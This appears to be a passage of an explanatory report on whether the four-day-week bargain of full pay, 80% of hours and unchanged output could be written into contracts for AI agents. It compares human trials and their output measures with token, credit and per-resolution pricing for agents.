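# Can the four-day-week bargain of full pay, fewer hours and the same output be written into contracts for AI agents?

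## What is the 100-80-100 bargain, and what would its terms mean for an AI agent?

The 100-80-100 bargain is a form of the four-day week. Employees keep 100% of their pay and work about 80% of their previous hours, and in exchange they commit to keeping output at 100% of its previous level. Employers in many countries have tried it since 2018, mostly with office staff. Some of the same office work now goes to AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that use tools to carry out a task in several steps with little human direction. A company that supplies an AI agent could in principle promise its customers something similar, with the same fee, a fifth less of whatever goes into the work, and no fall in output. Whether that promise means anything depends on what the three numbers refer to when no employee is doing the work.

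### The bargain among people

Under the 100-80-100 bargain, a worker keeps full pay and works 80% of the previous weekly hours, while output must stay at or above its previous level. Output per hour therefore has to rise by at least a quarter (1/0.8 = 1.25). Pay per hour also rises by a quarter, but pay per unit of output does not rise, which is why an employer can afford the arrangement. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy, an economist whose comment appears in Perpetual Guardian's *The Four-Day Week* (2019), calls a cut from 40 hours to 32 a pay rise in the form of leisure, for which the business wants higher productivity in return.

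Andrew Barnes, founder of the New Zealand trust and estate management company Perpetual Guardian, had read studies suggesting that office workers are productive for only a few hours a day. He told the Institute of Directors' *The Perpetual four-day week* (2019) that he wondered whether people would work differently if he gave them a day off on condition that they maintained their output. In March 2018 the company began an eight-week trial in which all 240 staff worked 30 hours a week, were paid for 37.5, and had to deliver a standard week's output. Barnes later summarised the rule in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Four-Day Workweek*: "We pay 100% income for 80% time, as long as we get 100% output." In 2019 he and Charlotte Lockhart founded 4 Day Week Global to spread the idea. The organisation has trademarked the formula, and its *What is the 100:80:100™ rule for the 4 day week?* dates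 the model to the 2018 trial.

Part-time work and compressed hours are older arrangements that resemble the bargain but have different terms. Armitage, Souter and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week*, distinguish the bargain from both. Part-time pay falls in proportion to hours, so someone working four days gets 0.8P for 0.8H. Nobody expects five days' output from her, though Barnes complains that employers often get it from mothers returning to work. Staff on compressed hours still owe H, but work it over fewer days. The label "four-day week" covers all these arrangements and others. Auf der Landwehr, Topp and Neumann (2025), in *When Less is More*, counted 11 schedules in use, including four ten-hour days, 32 hours over four days, and alternating four-day and five-day weeks. They also found that some employers keep salaries the same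 while others adjust them to the hours worked.

Under the 100-80-100 bargain, the employer gives up a claim on the worker's time and gets a claim on results instead. The number of days is incidental. At Perpetual Guardian, some people take two half days, and others, often parents, work five shorter days. Juliet Schor, the sociologist and economist who led the research on 4 Day Week Global's trials, says in SAP's *The future of work may be just four days long* that many companies have spent years trying to pay by results rather than time, but very few have managed it. She says this model gets them part of the way. Sellers of AI agents have been trying to make a similar change.

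### What customers buy when they buy an AI agent

*AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a general-purpose AI model inside a loop, in which the software observes its surroundings, plans, calls tools, updates its memory and checks what happened. An ordinary chatbot only produces text. To qualify for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents in actual use, a system had to do most of a task independently, choose its own tools and cope with incomplete instructions.

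In this report, the provider is the company that supplies the AI agent and receives payment, and the customer is the organisation that deploys the agent and pays for it. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies such deals, calls the customer "the principal" and the provider "the agent". To avoid confusion, this report uses "AI agent" only for the software, which is never a party to a contract.

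Most charges are based on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes, which average about three quarters of an English word. Under usage-based pricing, the customer pays for what the agent consumes or does, such as tokens, credits or conversations, whether or not the work succeeds. Under outcome-based pricing, the customer pays only when the provider records a result that the contract defines. The usual example is a resolution, a customer-service request that counts as settled by the AI agent under the contract's rule. Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, explains why sellers moved away from the flat price per user that was normal for software. An extra user of an ordinary program costs the seller almost nothing, but every run of an AI model adds computing costs, and heavy customers use orders of magnitude more computing than light ones. The provider therefore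 has a cost it could reduce under the bargain.

### Pay and output carry over, with changes

Unlike a wage, which goes to the person who does the work, the fee for an AI agent goes to a company. The agent is not paid and does not sign the contract. Holding the fee at P is simple enough if the customer pays a lump sum or a price per result, but it is awkward under usage-based pricing. If the agent uses a fifth fewer tokens, the bill falls by about a fifth, so a provider that keeps its promise earns less, as a worker would by going part-time.

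For an AI agent, output means tasks or results, such as requests resolved, invoices processed or software faults fixed. The customer would want an output floor, a term that sets the least output or quality the provider must deliver, and would set it at the baseline. Armitage and colleagues distinguish performance, the observable quality of someone's work, from productivity, the countable output of that work, and a floor on the count alone would not guarantee quality. A raw count also depends on demand, because an agent can resolve only the requests it receives, so the floor probably has to be a rate, such as the share of incoming requests resolved.

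Even then, somebody has to judge each result. Gupta found outcome-based prices only where results could be observed and audited well enough to bill for, which in his sample meant customer service. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) adds that evaluating an AI agent's work is noisy and costly, and that the evaluator is often another AI system. For programming work, a provider might count equivalent engineering hours, an estimate of how long a human engineer would have taken to produce what the AI agent produced. Despite its name, this estimate measures output, Q, and gives no information about H.

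### Nothing quite stands in for hours

In the human bargain, the employment contract counts labour in hours. Each hour at work is also one the worker would like to have free, and the employer can see whether she is there. For an AI agent, three different quantities fill these roles: the customer usually pays by the token, the provider pays for the computing, and the customer can measure the running time.

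Tokens are the obvious candidate, but the amount of text each one represents can change. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave Claude Opus 4.7 a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and warned that the same input could produce between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, ran one long set of instructions through the old and new versions and got 5,039 and 7,335 tokens, a ratio of 1.46. If a provider cut the text its agent handles by 20% but switched tokenizers in the same month, the token count would rise by 8% at a ratio of 1.35. With the reverse switch, the count would fall by about a quarter even if the agent handled as much text as before.

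An AI agent's token use also varies far more than a worker's contracted weekly hours. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models released in 2025 each attempt 500 software-repair problems four times. For the same model on the same problem, the most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Token use also did not closely follow experts' estimates of how long a developer would need, with a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. About 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour. The models are no longer current and the exact ratios will have changed, but a 20% cut is small compared with a twofold difference between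 runs of the same problem, so a customer could detect it only by averaging over many tasks.

Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, and that the costly runs involved a lot of re-reading and re-editing of the same files. This is the most encouraging finding for anyone who wants to apply the bargain to AI agents, because the human version relies on slack in the working week and this repeated work is a similar kind of slack.

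Computing itself is closer to what the provider gives up. For the most common design of language model, *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), a paper on AI in education, gives the approximation

FLOPs ≈ 2Nn

where FLOPs are arithmetic operations, N is the number of the model's parameters (its internal numerical settings) active for each token, and n is the number of tokens read and written. With N fixed, tokens and computing move together, and *Chain-in-Tree* (2025), a study of cheaper ways to search through a model's reasoning steps, uses token counts as a proxy for computing on exactly that condition. But N need not stay fixed. A provider can cut computing by a fifth, with every token still in place, by running a model a fifth smaller. If the customer believes it is still paying for the larger one, that is model substitution. It resembles a law firm that bills for the partner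 and sends the trainee: the hours are right and the labour is not.

Measuring computing in money makes the result depend on prices, which can change for reasons unrelated to how much computing an agent uses. In *ReproBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce software vulnerabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost the most per run, $1.92 on average, though it processed fewer tokens than the rival model GLM-5.2. Two other models used computing but cost nothing because their providers were offering them for free. A plain token count can also mislead, because it adds together tokens with very different prices. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges a fortieth of the normal input price when the model re-reads text stored in the provider's cache.

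*Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026), a particle-physics paper, includes a log of the AI agents used for it over about two months, broken down by model. The log is a good example of how much these measures differ. The last two columns below are calculated from the others by division.

| Model | Messages | Tokens (billions) | Cost at list price | Tokens per message | Cost per billion tokens |
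|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3,708 | 1.46 | $1,038 | 394,000 | $711 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11,599 | 3.20 | $4,821 | 276,000 | $1,507 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,607 | 0.73 | $363 | 454,000 | $497 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38,603 | 10.34 | $8,022 | 268,000 | $776 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8,389 | 2.25 | $1,605 | 268,000 | $713 |

Opus 5 handled more than three times as many tokens as Fable 5 for about 1.7 times the money. Cache reads made up 97% of the input, and without the discount on them the project would have cost around $100,000 at list price instead of $18,000.

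Running time has the advantage that customers can measure it themselves. Providers also price speed separately. The software firm CloudZero reports a fast mode for Claude Opus 5.5 that runs up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price, while Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists slower batch processing at half the standard rate for Sonnet 4.6. A provider could therefore cut running time by 20% by spending more. It could also run several copies of the agent in parallel, which shortens the wait but may well increase the total computing.

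That leaves the number of model calls, meaning how often the agent uses its model during a task. Calls are easy to count, but they vary greatly in size. *TokenCast* (2026), a method for forecasting token use, starts from the fact that each action can trigger further calls and that every later call carries the text left by earlier ones, so the tenth call usually uses more tokens than the first. A provider could reduce the count by packing more into each call. The count also leaves out work done outside the model. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) points out that one user request may set off searches, tool use and checks as well as model calls.

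A contract could use any of these measures if it specified the model, the tokenizer and the treatment of cached text. The parties would then have to rewrite it whenever the provider upgraded, which happens several times a year.

### Three deals, with different people in them

The formula could apply to AI agents in three ways.

In a supply contract, the customer and the provider are the parties. The fee stays at P, the provider's spending on computing falls from C to 0.8C, and output stays above the floor. If output falls below the floor, the customer might get a service credit, which reduces future bills. The provider keeps the 0.2C it saves. On paper this is the nearest match to the human bargain, because the party that promises the output also keeps the savings. But managers told Schor that demanding higher productivity was unlikely to work unless workers got something in return, and they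 gave workers the free day. A provider on a fixed fee doesn't need that incentive, because it already saves money on every token it doesn't use. The worry is that it will cut effort the customer cannot see, which economists call moral hazard.

An AI developer, the company that trains the model and often the provider as well, could make a public commitment without another party. It might announce that its agents will do the same work with less computing, or that quality will not slip as it makes its models cheaper to run. Such a commitment is easier to make than a contract, but no customer's fee or baseline is tied to it, so it is hard to see who would notice a breach or what they would be owed.

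The time-off deal is between an employer and its staff. The employer, who is the customer in the supply contract, brings in AI agents and cuts employees' hours to 0.8H on full pay, while people and software together keep output at Q₀ or better. Schor argues for using AI this way, saying that a company with a labour-saving technology can either lay off part of its workforce or have everyone work a little less. Neumann and Šmite (2026), in *Beyond Establishing the Four-Day Workweek*, note that OpenAI has encouraged employers to consider this use of AI. The hours in this deal are worked by people, so the problem of measuring them goes away.

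In the human bargain, the person who promises the output also gets the time off. An employee who signs up at Perpetual Guardian does the work herself and is at home on the fifth day, so she has a reason to look for wasted time. She also knows where it is, such as in the hour-long meeting that could take 30 minutes. With AI agents, one party can make the promise while another gets the reward. In the time-off deal, the provider may answer for what the software does, while the day off belongs to employees who did not build it and cannot repair it. If the agent's work gets worse, they will probably have to give up their Friday to put it right. The provider loses nothing unless the employer has written a penalty into the supply contract.

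## How did the human trials write and check the promise of output?

Perpetual Guardian's staff are still contracted to work 37.5 hours a week, but the company gives a day off to those who opt in and meet agreed productivity targets. Barnes told the Institute of Directors that section 65 of New Zealand's Employment Relations Act obliges an employer to define normal hours and normal starting and finishing times, and that the company could not get a variation. So he made the day off a gift: "I gift you a day off. Your normal working hours remain the same."

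### A gift that the employer can take back

Gillian Service, an employment lawyer who contributed to Perpetual Guardian's white paper, thought the biggest difficulty for any company was conceptual, because New Zealand employment law assumes that people have set hours or earn pay for the hours they work, while this policy rewarded productivity. The company avoided most of the trouble by leaving contracted hours unchanged. Because it still paid for five days, a week of annual leave still counted as five days. But staff also earned leave as if they worked five days, so Barnes asked for one day of charity work per quarter in return. He admits this doesn't help the company's finances, but he thinks it reminds employees that the gift is worth something. Employees don't get a free day in a week with a public holiday.

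The white paper also reproduces the company's opt-in form. It has four blank lines for the employee's productivity measures. By signing, she accepts that her terms of employment have not changed and that the policy "does not form a contractual term" of them. The company may vary or remove the policy at any time, at its sole discretion and with reasonable notice, and its reasons need not have anything to do with whether she met her measures. Management may also take an individual out of the scheme on several grounds, including these:

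- She misses the agreed measures within the review period.
- She fails to compile and analyse her own figures and hand them to her manager before the review meeting.
- Her team misses its measures or its customer service standards, even if she met hers.
- A project, a client complaint, the workload or colleagues' leave requires her to work her contracted hours.
- She does not meet the policy's eligibility criteria.

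She also agrees to come in or answer calls and emails at short notice.

As a contract, this is very lopsided. An employee who hits every target can still lose her free day, and under the form's wording she has no contractual claim to it. The employer has no real claim to the output either, but if output falls, it can stop giving the day. A manager can decide this without a court or agreed proof of breach. This works because the company gives the day off one week at a time and can check recent output before giving the next one.

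The customer of an AI agent is in a weaker position. The provider saves on computing while the agent runs, before the customer has seen the result, and the customer cannot take that saving back. The customer can only withhold some of the fee or leave. But a provider would probably not spend money on making its agent more efficient if the customer could cancel the deal for reasons unrelated to performance.

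South Cambridgeshire District Council, in the east of England, wrote the bargain differently. The Productivity Institute's *Local government* (2026) describes the fifth day off there as a reward that staff earn by working more efficiently and intensely, with no automatic right to it. Staff opt in, as at Perpetual Guardian. Under the council's *Productivity Policy*, new starters must complete six weeks' service and their mandatory training before joining, and casual and agency workers cannot join. However, the policy calls the free time a "contracted" rest day, a word that Perpetual Guardian's form avoids.

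The council also asks for a smaller rise in output per hour than a true 100-80-100 bargain does. Press releases about its scheme usually mention 80% of hours, and South Cambridgeshire District Council's *What is a four-day week?* puts the figure at around 85%, but the policy itself requires 100% of the work in 86.5% of contracted hours (32 out of 37). Output per hour therefore has to rise by about 16% (1/0.865 = 1.156) instead of 25%.

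### Managers' ratings, staff surveys and company accounts

At Perpetual Guardian, employees proposed their own measures of productivity. Christine Brotherton, the company's head of people and capability, says in the white paper that the company then built agreements around these measures, covering response times, accuracy and service. This makes sense in a business whose teams do very different work, but it leaves no company-wide total to compare before and after the trial.

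The evidence on output from the 2018 trial comes instead from Jarrod Haar, a professor of human resource management at Auckland University of Technology. He asked managers to rate their teams before and immediately after the trial. Ratings of ordinary work did not change, so Haar concluded that staff had done five days' work in four. Ratings of creativity, customer service and helpfulness to colleagues rose. Barnes goes further and says that overall productivity rose.

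Managers know their teams' work well, but these managers were in the trial too, so reporting a fall in output put their own free day at risk. Eight weeks is also short enough for people to keep up an unusual effort, and some losses would take longer to appear. In an appendix to the same white paper, Tina Huesing and Elizabeth George of the University of Auckland warn that less time at work leaves fewer opportunities to innovate. The higher creativity ratings don't settle this, since Haar attributes them to teams working out how to fit their jobs into four days.

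The largest study of the bargain did not measure output. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and two colleagues published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, using companies that 4 Day Week Global had recruited in six cohorts between February 2022 and June 2024. Soon, a company that sells scheduling software, describes the study's design in its summary *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?* (2026). The researchers surveyed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations before and after a six-month trial, and compared them with 285 employees at 12 American companies that had expressed interest but did not take part.

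Average weekly hours per company fell from 39.21 to 34.01, a cut of 13%, so output per hour had to rise by only about 15% to keep output level. One reason the cut was smaller than the 20% expected from dropping one workday in five is that 82% of the companies offered a standard four-day week, while the others combined it with something else or shortened hours in another way. Burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a five-point scale and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 out of 10, while neither changed significantly in the comparison group.

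Employees or companies reported all of these figures themselves, including the hours. Soon notes that the researchers collected no data on productivity, revenue or service levels. The companies joined on the understanding that output would hold, but the study can't show whether it did. One indirect sign that it held is that average hours per company were still 33.91 a year after the start, since a business that was losing output would presumably have brought its staff back on Fridays. But owners may keep a popular policy despite a modest loss, and companies that had dropped it may have been less inclined to answer another survey.

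The British pilot of 2022 collected some business data. According to ITPro's *UK's four-day week trial ends, leads to reduced burnout and sick days*, the research organisation Autonomy ran it from June to December with two campaign groups, including 4 Day Week Global, and with Cambridge University and Boston College. It covered 61 companies and about 2,900 employees. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of research on shorter hours at full pay, classes the pilot as a before-and-after study that used surveys and company records, and lists no control group. The survey had 1,967 respondents at the start and 1,682 at the end.

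Revenue rose by an average of 1.4% over the pilot among the 23 companies that supplied the figure. The other 38 might have done better or worse. Revenue is also a poor measure of output over six months, because it depends on prices and demand and often arrives well after the work. UK consumer prices were rising at around 10% a year at the time, so if the companies didn't adjust their revenue for inflation, they could have done slightly less work and still reported a 1.4% rise. The pilot does give decent evidence that these 23 businesses did not collapse, which many employers want to know first.

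Company leaders judged the output in a study of 15 small and medium-sized Australian firms, published in 2026 in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*. Digital Today's *Australian SMEs four day week full pay trial shows no productivity drop* reports that researchers from Deakin and Swinburne universities interviewed leaders who had tried cutting hours to 80% on full pay. Nearly half said productivity had risen and the rest said it had stayed the same, according to The Daily Aus' *New study finds no productivity loss under 4-day work week*.

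Each firm decided for itself what productivity meant. Time Out's *Australia just proved a four day work week can boost productivity* (2026) lists revenue, profit, staff turnover and absenteeism among the measures. Turnover and absenteeism can affect output but do not measure it, so a firm could improve on both while serving fewer clients. Productivity was also not every firm's main goal, since the researchers quoted in Safety+Health's *Four-day workweek trial earns high marks from Aussie employers* found that six of the 15 firms mainly wanted to reduce burnout.

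Still, 14 of the 15 kept the shorter week. Leaders of small firms usually notice when work stops getting done, and they bear much of the cost. Their decision to continue is better evidence than what they told an interviewer, although it shows only that they thought the whole package was worth having. The fifteenth firm said bad timing was a large part of why it stopped, because it was already going through major change.

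### Twenty-four indicators in South Cambridgeshire

Of these employers, the council came closest to testing the promise against figures that outsiders could inspect. Its trial began in January 2023 with about 450 desk-based staff, and waste crews joined later. The council already tracked its services with performance indicators, such as the share of calls its contact centre answered and the time it took to decide planning applications. Researchers at the universities of Cambridge and Salford compared 24 of these indicators during the 15 months of the trial with earlier years, using regressions that allowed for seasonal variation.

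The University of Salford's *University team advises Council on Four Day Working Week benefits* (2024) reported that 22 of the 24 measures had improved or stayed the same. BBC News' *Council's four-day week 'maintains service'* reported that eleven had improved, and a draft press release from South Cambridgeshire District Council gives another eleven with no significant difference. The two that got worse were the share of housing rent collected and the average number of days taken to re-let an empty council home.

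A second report in July 2025 covered 27 months, and the University of Bradford joined the research team. This time 21 of 24 measures had held steady or improved, according to the University of Salford's *Reports showcase four-day week performance* (2025). In the same announcement, the leader of Cambridge City Council, which shares its planning service with South Cambridgeshire, said the proportion of household planning applications decided on time had risen from 75% at the start of the trial to around 95%. The new decline was in tenants' satisfaction with repairs. Councillors voted in July to make the four-day week permanent.

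"Stayed the same" here means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. With only 15 or 27 monthly figures, a moderate decline could go undetected, and an indicator that a council reports quarterly gives even fewer figures. A contract that relied on the same test would favour the supplier, who would pass whenever the data were too noisy to show a failure.

Later in 2025 the communities secretary, Steve Reed, wrote to the council to express "deep disappointment" about the services that had got worse. Local Government Lawyer's *Government and district council at loggerheads over performance of services* reports the reply from the council's leader, Bridget Smith. She attributed the drop in rent collection to the cost-of-living crisis, which had affected collection nationally, and said the figure had stayed above the level at which the council would intervene. She also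 said the council was still in the top quarter nationally for re-letting homes and had set itself a very hard target. According to the draft press release, the council was aiming to re-let homes in 17 days, while the best-performing quarter of councils averaged 37, and returned homes now often need extensive work.

The cost of living, rather than the shorter week, could plausibly explain the rent figures, and the state of the returned homes could explain the delays. Ranking in the top quarter nationally shows that the service is good compared with other councils, but staff under this bargain promise to match their own previous output, and the council did not do so on re-letting.

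Smith defended the repairs record by saying that an outside contractor runs the service and that its staff had taken no part in the four-day week. If so, we can learn almost nothing about shorter hours from tenants' falling satisfaction. But the council's list of significant improvements includes the percentage of council house repairs completed within 24 hours. If the same contractor does those repairs, as Smith's letter suggests, the council cannot credit the four-day week with that improvement either. At least one of the 24 indicators, and perhaps two, measured the work of people still on their old hours.

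The pandemic makes it harder to choose a baseline. The universities concluded that every service they monitored held steady or improved, after discounting variations caused by COVID. But unusual baseline years can also make a trial look better than it was, since a service recovering from the pandemic will improve whatever hours its staff work. The TaxPayers' Alliance's *New analysis raises questions of four-day week trial's success* made this objection to the results of the first three months. The council had counted nine of 16 indicators as better than in 2022, while the alliance counted five as better than in the years before the pandemic. The alliance is a campaign group that was petitioning against the scheme at the time, but the choice of comparison year clearly matters, and supporters and opponents will choose different ones.

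The council's staffing also changed during the trial. Before it, the council filled only about eight in ten of the jobs it advertised and used agency workers to cover gaps. Afterwards, applications more than doubled, the number of leavers fell by over 40%, and the council saved £399,263 a year, mostly because it needed fewer agency staff. Having permanent planners who know their cases may have done a lot to speed up planning decisions. This is a good result for residents, but it is weaker evidence that the same people did the same work in less time. This part of the benefit would not carry over to AI agents, which don't choose jobs for the extra day off.

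### Who checks the checker?

The researchers analysed South Cambridgeshire District Council's trial for free and let the council see drafts. The council's *Independent analysis of the trial* calls this normal practice and publishes the correspondence. In *Comments on draft report*, council officers asked for the figures on business rates and council tax to be analysed only at year end, because that is how others judge the council's performance. The researchers kept their monthly analyses in the report but removed both measures from the list of results in the summary.

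The request is defensible, since households usually pay council tax in instalments and the monthly figures mean less than the annual one, but it changed the measure after the results were in. Officers also asked for a section comparing performance with the council's own targets. One of the researchers added it, while remarking that those results were easier to take out of context than the regressions and offering to "defer to you on whatever is useful for your purposes". These exchanges show how much influence the organisation under test can have on a report described as independent, though they don't show that the findings are wrong.

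In 2023 the council's Conservative group had already accused it of "tampering" with the first report, by the Bennett Institute for Public Policy at Cambridge, and said that officials' edits had artificially improved the results, as BBC News' *Cambridgeshire* reported. The council told Eichler (2023) that it had clarified confusing language, removed quotations it did not have permission to use, and shortened the text. One disputed quotation came from a manager who had used their own day off to finish the team's outstanding work. In the full version the manager also described learning to share out the work better, so the Conservatives' extract was selective too.

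One outside check came from the previous government, which issued the council with a Best Value Notice, a formal warning about value for money, in November 2023. Smith says that the notice required the council to supply about 200 pieces of performance data every week for a year, and that officials never raised a concern about performance in that time. The notice expired in November 2024.

The other check was a survey of residents, who receive the services. They noticed no significant difference in nine services and a decline in three. Satisfaction with councils fell nationally from 62% in 2022 to 56% in 2024, so the four-day week may not have caused the three declines. But residents' impressions did not perfectly match the council's indicators, and a customer's impressions may well differ from a supplier's indicators too.

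### Volunteers, reorganised work and hidden hours

All these employers volunteered, so they probably had slack to remove, or managers who were good at removing it, and their results may not carry over to others. Fan and colleagues accept this. According to Soon, they think the findings likely overestimate the true effect, because participating companies may have been more supportive of flexible work and well-being from the start. They did not assign companies at random because they considered it infeasible when the change covered a whole firm and most of the firms were small. They call for a government-sponsored randomised study.

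Their comparison group partly answers the objection, because those companies had also been interested in a four-day week and their employees' well-being did not improve. But the group is small, and according to New Atlas, its companies were all American and leaned towards nonprofits and social services.

That employers volunteered for the trials is less of a problem for a contract than for a public policy. A government that wants everyone on a four-day week needs to know how the average employer would do, but a customer and a provider only need to know about each other, and a provider that offers to hold output steady has also volunteered. They still can't use the trials' success rate to estimate their own chance of success.

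A harder problem is that the companies changed more than their hours. Every company in the study by Fan and colleagues reorganised its work before the trial began. Compared with people whose hours had not fallen, burnout improved by 0.271 points for employees whose hours fell by eight or more and by 0.098 points for those who cut one to four hours. This suggests that shorter hours helped, but companies with large cuts did no better than those with small ones. Either the individual figures measure hours more precisely, or much of the benefit comes from working somewhere that has just reorganised itself. We can't tell which from this study.

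Supporters of the bargain can fairly reply that the shorter week is meant to prompt reorganisation, since the same staff had not shortened their meetings in years of five-day weeks. Whether the gain comes from reorganisation or rest doesn't matter much to someone adopting the whole package, but it does for AI agents. A provider can copy the reorganisation, for instance by cutting repeated searches, but has nobody to rest. South Cambridgeshire council argues that its staff can work so intensely for four days only because they then recover over a longer weekend. If that is right, some of the gain will not transfer to agents.

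Output can also hold because people quietly work the hours they have supposedly given up. The manager in South Cambridgeshire did this, at least in the early weeks, and staff at Perpetual Guardian agree to be reachable on their day off. In the study by Fan and colleagues, employees reported that their week had shortened by 4.72 hours on average, which suggests that hidden work does not explain everything. But they knew they were in a widely publicised trial, and many of them wanted it to succeed. The promises of output and fewer hours need separate checks, because the easiest way to keep one is to break the other.

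Failed attempts are harder to find in this literature than successful ones. Seminal's *Could a four-day week work for everyone?* reported in November 2026 on Four4All, a project with €3.4 million in EU funding that will include case studies of failed experiments. The University of Salford, which leads the project, says the combined data cover around 390 firms and 12,000 workers. Until such case studies are published, nobody can give a good estimate of how often employers try the bargain and find that output drops.

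### Enforceable, checked or taken on trust

| Trial | Who judged output | What they used | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual Guardian, 2018 | Managers | Ratings of their own teams before and after | Permanent opt-in policy; company may withdraw the free day |
| British pilot, 2022 | The companies | Revenue, from 23 of 61 | No penalty in the reported terms |
| Fan and colleagues, 2025 | Nobody | No measure of output | Shorter hours persisted at 12 months |
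| South Cambridgeshire, 2023–2025 | University researchers, using council data | 24 service indicators against earlier years | Council explained three declines and made the policy permanent |
| Australian firms, 2026 | The firms' leaders | Whatever each firm chose | 14 of 15 continued |

Perpetual Guardian's promise of output was the most enforceable, but only in the sense that one side could end the arrangement at will. The same form of promise would not help a customer who wanted compensation for lost output, because the employee never owes any. South Cambridgeshire's promise was by far the best checked, but more than two years after the start the parties were still arguing about the baseline, the choice of indicators and the causes of three declines. Missing an indicator had no automatic consequence for the scheme as a whole; the council gave its explanations and councillors voted.

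The British and Australian companies mostly relied on trust, which was reasonable. An employer sees the work every day, suffers directly if it gets worse, and can call people back to work on Fridays. It can use a vague measure of output because it has many other ways to notice a problem. A customer that buys work from an AI agent has fewer, and would need to put more into the contract than any of these employers did.

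## What happens to the bargain under each way of charging for an AI agent?

The employers in these trials paid the same salaries whether or not their staff found ways to save time. Customers pay for AI agents in at least six ways, and the payment method determines who keeps the savings when an agent uses less computing to do the same work.

### What customers pay for in late 2026

Tokens are the basic unit, but a business that wants its support emails answered can seldom guess how many tokens that will take. Many sellers of agents therefore charge for something easier to recognise. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, offers most of the alternatives for its agent platform, Agentforce. In May 2025 it introduced credits, with each action the agent performs, such as updating a customer record, costing 20 credits, or $0.10 (Salesforce, 2025). Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing*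 also lists $2 per conversation, $2 per resolution, and a flat $125 per user per month for unmetered use by employees. At launch, a conversation meant a 24-hour session with any number of actions. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* points out that a quick password reset therefore cost as much as a long billing dispute.

Credits are more like a private currency than a measure of computing. A Salesforce credit costs half a cent and a HubSpot credit costs one cent, and each company decides how many credits a piece of work uses. HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, also charges for results in credits. In April 2026 it switched from charging $1.00 for every conversation its customer-service agent handled to charging 50 credits, or $0.50, for every conversation the agent resolved.

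Several other sellers of customer-service agents also charge by the resolution. Fin, an agent from the company formerly called Intercom, costs $0.99 per resolution. Customers pay at most once per conversation and nothing for failed attempts (Sher, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*). Zendesk charges $1.50 for resolutions bought in advance and $2.00 for the rest, according to *How Much Does Zendesk AI Cost in 2026?* by Abbas (2026), who works for a competitor but took the rates from Zendesk's own price table in September. In July Salesforce began selling a ready-made Help Agent, charging only per resolution and not metering the underlying usage. Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin in September (Salesforce, 2026), so it now sells resolutions at both $0.99 and $2. The sellers define a resolution differently, so these prices are only roughly comparable.

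The Information reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had also recently given some major customers the option of paying only for completed tasks, such as handling customer-support interactions (*OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*).

Some contracts link the fee to the customer's finances. Salesforce will write custom contracts in which the fee depends on the extra revenue its agents bring in or the service costs they save, according to 董's *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he would like to charge $2 because the software had earned the customer $20 or $40, rather than because it had completed a certain number of calls. *Salesforce’s Outcome-Based Pricing* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes talks with a large American platform whose agent handles 1,500 interactions a day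 with merchants who have stopped trading there. Salesforce was discussing either a price based on outcomes or an unlimited agreement, which are nearly opposite ways to charge for the same agent.

Many customers end up paying a mixture of charges. Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent with any helpdesk* lists a version that costs $29 a month for each member of staff on top of the $0.99, and Zendesk's *Pricing for the #1 AI customer service solution* lists staff seats at $19 to $115 a month, plus charges for some usage. Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Put AI Agents on Usage Meters* (2026) adds that monday.com, which makes work-management software, sells seats plus credits, and that Meta plans to combine subscriptions with a charge for tokens. Microsoft said in March that its customers still preferred to pay per user.

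### A $5,000 bill

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks a month and uses 50,000 tokens on each. At $10 per million tokens, the customer pays $5,000 for 500 million tokens. The provider then removes some needless re-reading of files, and the agent gets the same results from 40,000 tokens per task. The bill falls to $4,000. The provider now receives 80% of the pay for 80% of the tokens and 100% of the output, or 80-80-100.

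If computing costs the provider $6 per million tokens, its costs fall from $3,000 to $2,400 and its profit from $2,000 to $1,600. It would have done better to make the agent more wasteful. At 60,000 tokens per task the customer would pay $6,000 and the provider would make $2,400. In general, for T tokens with a price p and a cost c per token,

profit = (p − c)T

so whenever the provider sells tokens at a profit, using fewer of them costs it money.

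To restore full pay, the provider could raise its price to $12.50 per million tokens (10/0.8). The customer would again pay $5,000, and the provider would keep the $600 it saves on computing. But the customer would have to accept a 25% higher token price as a reward for the provider's efficiency. The new price would also make waste more profitable, because each million tokens would bring in $6.50 above cost instead of $4. If the agent went back to using 50,000 tokens per task, the bill would be $6,250. A higher token price therefore works only if the contract also caps the number of tokens.

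Now suppose the customer had agreed to pay $0.50 per completed task. The bill is $5,000 before the saving and $5,000 after it. Tokens are down to 80% and output is still at 100%, so all three numbers of the bargain appear although nobody has written a clause about them. The provider's profit rises from $2,000 to $2,600 and its margin from 40% to 52%. With r as the price per task and N as the number of completed tasks,

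profit = rN − cT

and every token the provider avoids is worth c to it. This is the incentive that the free day gives an employee.

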